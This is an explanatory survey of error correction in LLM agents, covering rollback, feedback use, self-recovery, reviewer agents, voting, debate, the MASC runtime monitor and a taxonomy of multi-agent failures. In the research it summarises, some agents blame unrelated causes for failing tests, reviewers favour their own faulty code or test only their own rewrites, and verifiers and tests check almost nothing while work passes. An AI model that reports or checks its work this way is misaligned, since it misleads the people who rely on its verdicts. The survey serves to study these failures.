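Reflexion could reset its simulated house after every failure. An agent on a real computer may have changed files, settings or accounts before it notices a mistake. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that a written lesson does not undo those changes. A rollback undoes at least some of them by returning the agent to a checkpoint, a saved state from earlier in the run.

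*Belayer* (2026), which deals with crashes during agent training, requires that the files, the state of running programs and the model's context in a checkpoint all come from the same point in the trace. If the harness restored only the files, the model's context would still describe edits that the files no longer contain. Replaying the recorded actions to rebuild a state is also unsafe, because many actions have a new effect each time they run. For example, a script that adds a line to a file would add it twice.

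If a rollback also erased everything the agent had learned, the agent could make the same mistake again. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the context and the environment together but passes on a memory of the failed attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* also separates claims about the abandoned state from knowledge that remains valid. If the coder in the shop example rolls back, "the order file uses semicolons" is still true, but "I have already saved a backup" may now be false.

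*Planarian* (2026) names three parties that may start a rollback: a user who notices a mistake, a harness that organizes a search through alternative plans, and an agent that decides to retry. The rollback itself does not find the error, so whoever starts it has to choose a checkpoint from before the error.

Many effects are outside the harness's control. If the coder emails the owner a wrong table, restoring the files will not recall the email. Wang, Wen and colleagues warn that an agent restored by current rollback frameworks can repeat a payment that already went through. They judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of 95 failed runs.

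### How well models use correct feedback

If a correction loop fails, the feedback may have been wrong, or the model may have failed to act on it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, separated these causes by making the feedback perfect. They had models write short texts under rules that a program can check, such as an exact word count, required words in certain positions or a list of forbidden words. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation. The models had eight revisions to satisfy all the rules.

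The average success rates of 19 models ranged from 17.4 percent for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0 percent, so the best models of 2026 have almost no trouble using exact feedback on tasks this simple. Among the other models, size did not reliably predict success. Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8 percent, while the much larger Qwen3 32B reached only 56.0 percent. Differences in first drafts do not explain such gaps, because when Llama 3.1 8B and three other open-weight models revised the same drafts to an exact length, Llama succeeded 43 to 77 percentage points more often than the others.

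Jiang and colleagues also looked at single edits and found that some models barely responded to certain requests. For example, Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change in length was zero for requests ranging from 10 words fewer to 20 words more.

In about 85 percent of the failed runs on exact-length tasks, the model repeated one of its earlier drafts word for word, even though the feedback had already listed what was wrong with it. Jiang and colleagues took runs that had started to repeat and deleted the earlier dialogue, leaving only the task, the current draft and its violations. Llama 3.1 8B then avoided repeating a draft on the next step 42 percentage points more often than with the full dialogue, and GLM-4 9B 49 points more often. But only 22 percent of the Llama runs and 8 percent of the GLM runs succeeded, compared with 11 and 3 percent with the full dialogue.

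Models can also resist good feedback on questions of fact and reasoning. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models often keep a wrong answer even when the critique comes from a model that has seen the correct answer. Changing how the model samples its answers helped only modestly. The cause is unclear, though the experiments ruled out the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning.

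Feedback from people is less exact but still useful. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted one error in each of a strong model's answers. In one example, they removed the condition from a database command, so it deleted all users instead of only the inactive ones. They then asked two models to improve the answers, giving them different amounts of simulated user feedback. The table shows how often the models fixed the error.

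| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| There is an error | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the error is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, resolved 89 percent of the problems that users had raised in real conversations when it was given the feedback, up from 70 percent without it. Qwen3-8B resolved 53 percent, up from 26 percent. An LLM judge decided whether a revision had addressed the feedback. Its decisions agreed well with those of human annotators on the planted errors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on the real conversations (0.24), so the results on real conversations are less reliable.

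A second experiment shows a risk in loops that use a model to choose between versions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the cases in which Gemini 3 Flash had solved the problem with feedback but not without it, and asked the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better. It chose the correct revision in 55 percent of the planted cases and 34 percent of the real ones. In the rest, it called a tie or preferred the revision that was still wrong.

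### Errors that agents repair without help

Agents rarely get a complete list of their violations. More often, they have to work out from a new screenshot or a tool's reply whether something went wrong. Duan and colleagues measured how often agents recover from errors under these conditions. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 traces from computer-use and web tasks. Two LLMs marked the errors, and three researchers checked every mark. The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors (52 percent) without outside help.

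| Model | Tasks | Errors | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop and browser | 588 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop and browser | 343 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop and browser | 271 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | Web | 201 | 32.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made fewer errors than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and recovered from a larger share of those it made. On the tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4 percent, Kimi K2.5 from 52.7 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8 percent, so easier tasks do not explain its higher recovery rate. GPT-5's lower figure is not directly comparable because it worked on different tasks in a different agent. Its traces also lacked the original screenshots, so the annotators may have missed some recoveries.

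Most recoveries were quick, with a median of two steps after the error on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although the slowest took 78 steps. When an agent visibly recognized an error, it usually did so after about one step. Experience within a run may help. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76 percent of later errors of the same type but only 48 percent of other types. However, some types of error may be easier to repair.

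Among 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed the task in 60.0 percent of those where they recovered from every error, 18.0 percent where they recovered from only some, and 20.6 percent where they recovered from none. A single remaining error may be enough to block a task. These figures do not prove that recovery caused the success, because an easy task makes both recovery and completion more likely.

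### Errors that leave no visible sign

Coding agents did far worse at noticing their own errors in a study from the Chinese company Tencent. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 73 programming tasks. In each task, an agent built one software feature in two to ten stages. In one task, for example, the first stage added a command that starts a job, the second a command that starts a job and waits for it to finish, and the third file uploads. The agent kept its code and session from stage to stage and could write and run its own tests. Hidden tests scored every stage, but the agent never saw the results.

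The agents passed the first stage in 62.7 percent of runs, but the complete feature worked at the end of only 28.5 percent. Errors in one stage made the next more likely to fail. Agents passed the tests for a stage's new behavior 70.2 percent of the time if they had passed the previous stage, but only 22.6 percent if they had failed it. Task difficulty alone does not explain this gap, because Wang, Wu and colleagues found a similar one when they compared agents on the same stage of the same task.

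The agent did not notice the earlier error in 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failure. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. These figures come from labels by three LLMs, but the labels matched an independent human check in 56 of 60 sampled stages.

The agents' own tests gave little warning of errors. Of the stages that ended with the agent's tests passing, 52.7 percent also passed the hidden tests for the new behavior, barely more than the 50.4 percent for all stages. After a failed stage, the figure was 24.5 percent. One reason is that a test can contain the same misreading as the code. When the agent's last test failed, the agent often did not act on it. In 321 of 367 such stages, it blamed something unrelated or an older problem, but in only 23 of them had it run the test on the stage's starting code to confirm this.

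The agents had the information they needed. Wang, Wu and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the program passed the agent's tests, which covered every stated requirement, but failed the hidden tests. For each stage, they identified the source of the first expectation the program violated. In 34 stages, a specification the agent had received stated the expectation. In 12 it followed from the specifications, and in 14 it followed from the starting code.

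The results of FeatureArc and ReInBench differ partly because the studies count different errors. ReInBench counts every error from the moment it occurs, including slips that the agent undoes one step later. FeatureArc's figure covers only errors still in the code at the end of a stage, after the agent has had a chance to find the easy ones. Weaker models cannot explain the difference, because FeatureArc tested newer models than ReInBench did, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

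Another part probably comes from what the agent can see. A wrong click shows up on the next screenshot, which the harness adds to the context whether or not the agent suspects a problem. But code based on a wrong assumption may still run, and the error then stays hidden unless the agent writes a test that contradicts the assumption.

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) studied such silent errors outside programming. It collected errors that agents had made in simulated customer service and app tasks, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line, where the tool reports success. It then restored the state right after each error and let 12 models continue from there. Without help, the models corrected the error in 28 of 1,437 runs, or 2 percent.

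The models corrected 33 errors when they received a notice that an earlier action was wrong, and the same number when they also learned which action it was. Only a description of the error with a repair plan brought a clear improvement, to 151 corrected errors.

Agents in FeatureArc did better, repairing two thirds of the errors they noticed. This may be because they had found the errors themselves, and errors that are easy to find may also be easy to repair. In SecondChance, most models had to continue a run that another model had started, and some of the errors could not be fixed. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did use each hint. In one set of customer service tasks, it corrected 24 percent of the errors without help, 29 percent with a notice, 37 percent with the location and 42 percent with a plan.

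Dokme and colleagues counted a recovery as complete only if the agent also finished the task without damaging other data and, in the customer service tasks, told the user about the mistake. Across the study's tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered completely in 16 percent of runs without help and 27 percent with a plan. Ordinary task scores can miss incomplete recoveries. In AppWorld, a simulation of personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own check had left the original error in place, such as a duplicate payment.

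Of the 129 errors in the study, 15 were impossible to undo with the tools the agents had. Dokme and colleagues went through 30 runs state by state to find when repair stopped being possible. In all nine runs where they could identify the exact moment, repair became impossible with the erroneous action itself, so only a check before the action could have helped.

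## Agents that review one another's work

A second agent can check a piece of work before anything else depends on it. The reviewer may start with a fresh context, have evidence that the first agent lacked, or run on a different model. But it helps little if it makes the same mistake as the first.

### A separate reviewer

In a common arrangement, one agent writes and another reviews:

1. The writer receives the brief and produces the work.
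2. The harness passes the work to the reviewer, usually with the brief but without the writer's conversation.
3. The reviewer accepts the work, rejects it with comments, or rewrites it.
4. After a rejection, the writer revises the work from the comments, and the harness sends it back to the reviewer, up to a set limit.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten models as code reviewers, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The same ten models had written the code to fulfill change requests for real Python projects. For each model, Cuadron and Gupta paired 109 of its wrong implementations with its correct implementations of the same requests. The reviewers were not told which model had written the code, and they could write and run tests. On average, their verdicts were right 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

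Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, rejected only 8 percent of the correct implementations but accepted 77 percent of the wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra rejected 58 percent of the correct implementations and accepted 40 percent of the wrong ones, so it accepted correct and wrong code at about the same rate. Each of the three GPT models accepted 68 to 82 percent of its own wrong implementations, but only 37 to 52 percent of those by other models.

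This test was hard because the reviewers mostly faced errors that one check had already missed. The agents that wrote the code had submitted it as finished, usually after their own tests passed.

Reviewers catch more errors in short programs, but may still reject correct ones. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a coding agent that accepted none of 157 faulty HumanEval programs but rejected 26 of 143 correct ones. The agent was allowed to run the programs but almost never did. In 168 of the 171 reviews in which it used commands, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix, so these runs gave no evidence about the original.

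A false rejection, like a false test failure, often does little damage. When Cuadron and Gupta randomly told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that correct work had failed, the work still passed after about 98 percent of the needless repair rounds. A reliable verdict helps even without an explanation. Agents that handled 20 consecutive requests on the same project ended with fully working code in 51 percent of cases. The figure rose to 59 percent when, after each request that failed hidden tests, the agents received only the message "verification failed" and one chance to repair the work.

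### Voting and why independence matters

Voting does not require any agent to find an error:

1. The harness gives the same question to several agents, or several times to one model.
2. Each agent answers without seeing the other answers.
3. The harness counts the answers and returns the most common one.

This method is called self-consistency when it uses a single model. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that it raised accuracy on GSM8K by 17.9 percentage points when researchers introduced it.

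Voting reduces errors if the agents make different mistakes. Suppose three agents answer a yes/no question and each is wrong 20 percent of the time, independently of the others. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6 percent, and all three with probability 0.2³ = 0.8 percent. The majority is therefore wrong 10.4 percent of the time, about half as often as a single agent. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20 percent of the time, the same as a single agent.

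The same reasoning applies to a reviewer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

*FA* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20 percent of false claims, they jointly accept 4 percent when their errors are independent (*ρ* = 0) and 20 percent when their errors are identical (*ρ* = 1).

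Real models fall between these extremes. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim was only slightly lower for models from different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent. With another type of classifier, the rate was higher for models from different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent.

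The formula shows why choosing a reviewer from a different model family helps so little. If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15 percent reduces that share to 6.8 percent. A more accurate reviewer can therefore help more than one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's.

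Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge opposite claims separately, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors in the models' text answers. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

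### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice among three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but they may share more of those that remain.

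Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what this overlap does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation:

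*n* = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would amount to only about 2.6 independent votes (1/*φ*).

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0 percent of 1,000 items. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94 percent. The best single judge scored 71.8 percent, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong about one time in eleven. Some of the shared errors may be debatable, though, because the label counted as right was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed.

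If every model gets a question wrong, choosing among their answers can't help. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often this happens across 67 frontier models. It almost never happened on multiple-choice questions, but it did happen on open-ended maths and code, where estimates from pairwise correlations understated the rate by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. On the same science questions, the rate at which every model failed was close to zero with answer options but not without them. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make a panel of models look safer than it is for agents, whose work is mostly open-ended.

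### Debate over several rounds

Debate adds communication to voting:

1. Each agent answers the question on its own and explains its reasoning.
2. The harness shows each agent the other agents' answers and reasoning from the last round.
3. Each agent writes a new answer.
4. After a set number of rounds, the harness returns the majority answer.

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced multiagent debate and reported that it beat single-model baselines on six tasks. But debate uses much more computation than a single answer, so a fair comparison must give the alternative the same amount.

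*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) made this comparison with small models. Three agents debating for three rounds beat one agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 points on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and 5.7 points on CSQA (commonsense questions). Debate had no advantage over a majority vote among nine independent answers from the same model, and voting won by 2.3 points on CSQA. Both methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the agents read one another's answers.

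*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested whether the content of the other agents' reasoning helps. Ten copies of one model answered and revised over three rounds, then voted. In the debate, each copy saw the other nine answers. In isolated self-correction, each copy saw only its own earlier answer. In a further control, each copy saw reasoning about unrelated problems. The tasks were GSM-Hard, which puts larger numbers into grade-school maths problems, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

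| Task and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Isolated self-correction | Tokens per problem: debate / isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 18,240 / 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 23,816 / 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 / 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 17,401 / 6,170 |
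| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 / 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 18,723 / 7,009 |

Isolated self-correction scored higher than debate in every row and used less than half as many tokens. Debate scored significantly lower than the better of the two controls for Qwen and Ministral on both tasks, but the differences for Llama could be due to chance.

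Ministral did worst on GSM-Hard because its agents abandoned 70 percent of their right answers after reading the other agents' responses, and corrected only 11 percent of their wrong ones. At least one agent had the right answer on 53 percent of the problems, but the agents' vote produced it on only 21 percent. Qwen's agents corrected 19 percent of their wrong answers and abandoned 7 percent of their right ones, yet debate still scored lower than the controls. One likely reason is that agents that copy the majority no longer vote independently. On average, 83.5 percent of Qwen's agents agreed after the debate, compared with 73.0 percent after isolated self-correction.

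These results apply to debates among copies of small models without assigned roles. On GSM-Hard, each answer was limited to 350 tokens, and the agents saw only about 140 tokens of each other's reasoning, which may have cut off some good arguments.

### Groups that start mostly wrong

An average over many questions can hide opposite effects on easy and hard ones. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu (2026) grouped debates by how many agents were right at the start. The agents, mostly models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions, saw how many others had chosen each option, and answered again.

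On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right reached the right consensus 71 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the run, compared with 0 to 32 percent for groups that started mostly wrong. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the ranges were 94 to 100 percent and 0 to 36 percent. Increasing the group from 6 to 24 agents made no difference. Groups that mixed different models scored 60 to 66 percent on TruthfulQA, while their best member scored 71 to 77 percent alone.

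A filter that blocks harmful revisions and keeps helpful ones would have to detect whether the original answer was right, because, as Hu points out, a revision can only be harmful if it was. The same problem limited the gates and rollback rules for a single agent. Hu measured how well signals such as stated confidence and internal activations separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The best signals reached an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.89, depending on the model and dataset. AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a simulation, a filter needed about 0.96 to prevent groups from settling on wrong answers.

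Disagreement among the other agents offers some protection. In Hu's experiments, a unanimous wrong panel caused 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed one. Those agents did not see each other's arguments, however, so a lone agent with the right answer could not persuade the others. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, where agents exchanged reasoning, teams of different models overturned 63.7 percent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9 percent for teams of one model. Even so, debate offered no advantage over voting on the same budget.

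### Why later agents accept what earlier ones wrote

Agents in a debate can also fail because they do not react to one another's errors. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) explains this with two decisions. An agent that receives an earlier answer first either accepts it as authoritative or treats it as open to revision. If it revises the answer, it then has to produce a better one. A wrong answer can therefore stay unchanged, become right, or become a different wrong answer.

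Nilayam and colleagues call the first decision "detection" and argue that each model has its own detection threshold. They ran five-round debates with three agents and counted how often an agent changed its answer. The tasks included hard competition maths (MATH and AIME) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

| Model and task | Answers changed per round | New answers that were wrong | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round |
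|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MATH | 1.3% | 64% | 79.4% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, MATH | 3.1% | 73% | 80.2% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH | 9.2% | 79% | 75.9% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPQA | 1.7% | 53% | 68.6% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | 8.4% | 67% | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4.1, AIME | 21.0% | 84% | 36.7% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 11.9% | 94% | 42.0% | 33.0% |

Gemini and GPT-4.1 started with similar accuracy on MATH, but GPT-4.1 changed its answers seven times as often. Gemini also changed fewer answers than GPT-4.1 when reviewing its own work, which suggests that the threshold for changing an answer depends on the model and not just on the debate. If this account is right, pushing models harder to revise will do little good on hard problems, because most of the new answers will be wrong too. In a typical round on MATH, GPT-4.1 produced only about two newly correct answers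 per hundred.

Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower the score, so GPT-4.1 could gain 8.5 points on AIME even though 84 percent of its new answers were wrong. Nilayam and colleagues report that fewer than 2 percent of changes replaced a right answer. That is hard to reconcile with Llama's loss of 9 points, since 2 percent of its 426 changes is fewer than nine. Part of the loss may come from answers that the scoring program could not read, which are missing from the count of changes.

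A changed answer is also an imperfect measure of detection. An agent may notice an error but keep the answer because it can't find a better one, or change an answer without noticing an error. The low rates show that agents often pass on what they receive, but they do not prove that the agents believed it.

### A monitor that checks steps during the run

A runtime monitor watches the messages between agents and steps in when one looks wrong. The danger it addresses is easy to demonstrate. When Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive Self-Correction for Multi-Agent System via Prototype-Guided Next-Execution Reconstruction*, forced one agent in a group to give misleading output, accuracy on a set of algebra problems fell by up to 51.9 points. Their monitor, called MASC, works as follows:

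1. After each step, an encoder converts the task, the agents' roles and their outputs into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.
2. A predictor, trained only on normal steps, estimates the embedding of the current step from the task and the earlier steps.
3. The monitor compares this estimate with the actual step and with a prototype, a learned average of normal steps.
4. If the resulting score exceeds a threshold, a correction agent rewrites the step, and later agents see only the new version.

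The score for step *t* is

*s*(*t*) = *α*‖*x̂*ₜ − *x*ₜ‖² + *β*(1 − cos(*x̂*ₜ, *p*))

where *x*ₜ is the embedding of the actual step, *x̂*ₜ is the predicted embedding and *p* is the prototype. The first term is large when the step differs from what the history would suggest. The second is large when the prediction itself is unlike a normal step, and it helps most early in a run, when there is little history. The weights *α* and *β* set the balance between them.

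Shen and colleagues tested how well MASC detects errors on Who&When, a collection of failed multi-agent runs with the faulty steps marked. Without access to the right answers, MASC reached an AUROC of 0.78 on runs from hand-built systems and 0.76 on runs from automatically generated ones. GPT-4o-mini, asked to judge the steps one by one, scored 0.51 and 0.30. But MASC's accuracy at identifying the faulty step was only 21 and 22 percent, respectively.

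MASC improved accuracy on finished tasks much less than it improved detection. Shen and colleagues added MASC to four kinds of GPT-4o-mini teams and tested them on six benchmarks of general knowledge, maths and coding. Accuracy rose by 1.29 points on average. For teams that already used debate, it rose from 87.5 to 88.9 percent.

A weak monitor can make a team worse. On GSM8K, MASC raised average accuracy from 87.1 to 89.6 percent, but a monitor that used GPT-4o-mini's step-by-step judgements lowered it to 86.2 percent. Every false alarm may lead the correction agent to spoil a correct step, since it has no new evidence, only the conversation so far and an instruction to reconsider. Because MASC flags unusual steps, it may also miss an agent that follows a bad brief.

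### What a second agent contributes

The best-supported reason to add a reviewer is that it can see different evidence. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave LLM judges the same outputs with and without the material they were based on. In one example, an assistant answered that it could not estimate the cost of adding a second floor to a house from its sources. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the sources, it noticed that one of them included a price range.

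On a benchmark of factual claims, three judges scored 0.57 to 0.59 without the sources and 0.78 to 0.80 with them, where 0.5 is chance. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, yet the cheapest judge with the sources did much better than the most expensive one without them. In the shop example, this is a reason to give the reviewer the accountant's note as well as the planner's brief.

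A reviewer without the right evidence can make work worse. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise texts that were supposed to follow precise instructions, and measured the share of requirements the texts met. The share was 84 percent before revision. It fell to 70 percent when the model used feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, but rose to 87 percent when the model revised without feedback, and to 90 percent when it received an exact list of the unmet requirements. A judge that saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, which is a more realistic case, lowered the share nearly as much as the judge that knew nothing of the task.

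Using a different model as the reviewer can also help, although it is hard to tell whether the benefit comes from the reviewer being different or being better. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could not run the code, and returned either the original program or a corrected one.

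| Writer | Reviewer | Right before review | Fixed | Broken | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |

Reviews by Claude Opus 4.7, the stronger model, improved GPT-5.5's programs, but reviews by GPT-5.5 made Claude's programs worse, so using a different model as the reviewer is not enough to ensure improvement. Claude alone solved more problems than GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer, at about half the cost, so someone with access to both models would have done better to have Claude write the programs.

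Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found that different models notice partly different errors. Song planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus, each in a fresh session, found 64 of them, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. If the two models had missed errors independently, they would have found about 96 together. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, compared with 82 for the mixed pair, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore does not show whether the gain came from using a different model or a stronger one. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand.

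Two models can sometimes do better together than either does alone. In *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (Sakib and Das, 2026), Phi-3 and Gemma 2 answered questions, read each other's reasoning and answered again. On 58 cybersecurity questions, Phi-3 went from 35 right answers to 54, and Gemma 2 from 51 to 54. On 98 networking questions, Phi-3 improved from 82 to 90, but Gemma 2 fell from 89 to 88. Sakib and Das did not test each model revising alone, which was enough to produce large gains in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment.

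The evidence that a fresh context alone improves review is weak. In Song's experiment, a model reviewing its own material scored 28.6 percent in a new session and 27.1 percent when it continued the old one, on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. The difference was not significant. The new session also left out the original request, so the comparison changed two things at once. The relabelling by Chen and colleagues exposed more errors but did not improve the final answers.

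## Where the faults behind failed multi-agent runs enter

A check can stop a design error only if it covers the part of the system where the error enters. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) labelled what went wrong in traces from a large collection of multi-agent runs, and about 44 percent of their labels fall under "system design". Wang and colleagues, who also described the agent that renamed its own account, used traces to follow 95 multi-agent failures back to their first fault and found a defective original brief in only 4 percent of them. The first figure is a share of labels and the second is a share of failures, and neither directly shows how many failures a design error caused.

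### Fourteen kinds of failure

Cemri and colleagues ran seven open-source frameworks on coding, maths and general assistant tasks and collected 1,642 traces. Two of the frameworks, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company, with agents in roles such as programmer and tester. Failure rates ranged from 41 to 87 percent, though the frameworks worked on different benchmarks.

Six experts built the taxonomy, MAST, from 150 of the traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. They described the failures they saw without a predefined list, then grouped the descriptions until further traces added nothing new. Three annotators then independently labelled the same five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After three such rounds, covering only 15 traces in total, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88.

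OpenAI's o1 labelled the full collection, using the definitions and some labelled examples. It agreed with the experts on 94 percent of the labels in a test set (a kappa of 0.77). It missed about a quarter of the failures the experts marked, and about one in six of the failures it reported were false alarms.

| Category | Failure modes and their shares of all labels | Total |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognizing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) | 44.2% |
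| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) | 32.4% |
| Verification | Incorrect verification (9.1%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) | 23.5% |

A run can have several labels, and the percentages add up to 100 across all 14 modes, so they are shares of labels, not runs.

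In one trace from the framework AG2, a maths problem lacked the data needed to solve it. The assistant reported this, but its partner agent kept the conversation going by repeating the same instruction to continue. In another trace, an agent in charge of a phone app had the required username format but did not pass it to the supervisor agent. The supervisor did not request it, and its logins kept failing.

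### Wordle, chess and the meaning of "system design"

Cemri and colleagues say that failures in the system-design category happen during a run but often reflect choices that developers made before it. In one example, a request to ChatDev for a standard Wordle game with a daily five-letter word produced a program that took its words from a fixed list. The researchers then explicitly ruled out a fixed word bank and asked for a random new word each day. ChatDev again produced a fixed list, along with some new errors.

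They conclude that ChatDev's design is at fault, because a well-designed system should be able to work from a short, clear request. But the second request stated the requirement, so the user's brief was not the problem. ChatDev's standard prompts also pass the customer's task to every role, including the programmer and the code reviewer, so the agents that ignored the requirement probably had it in their context. A better workflow might have caught the mistake, but using a model that followed instructions more closely might also have prevented it.

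In the chess examples, the checks themselves were weak. A chess program from ChatDev went through the framework's review phases and passed superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled. It still had runtime bugs because no check compared it with the rules of chess. In a MetaGPT trace, the function that lists a piece's valid moves covers only pawns, followed by the comment "Add more piece logic here". The tests shown for the knight, bishop, rook, queen and king each try one move that should succeed, such as a knight going from b1 to c3, so a program that let every piece move anywhere would pass all five.

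Many of the verifiers the experts saw in the traces checked only whether the code compiled or contained "TODO" comments, even when prompted to check thoroughly.

The number of "system design" failures can depend heavily on the model. Cemri and colleagues ran MetaGPT 100 times with each of two open-weight models on the same set of programming problems. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, agents disobeyed the task specification in 12 runs and failed to recognize when to stop in 3. With the much smaller CodeLlama-7B, the counts were 94 and 76. The framework was the same, so its design cannot explain the difference.

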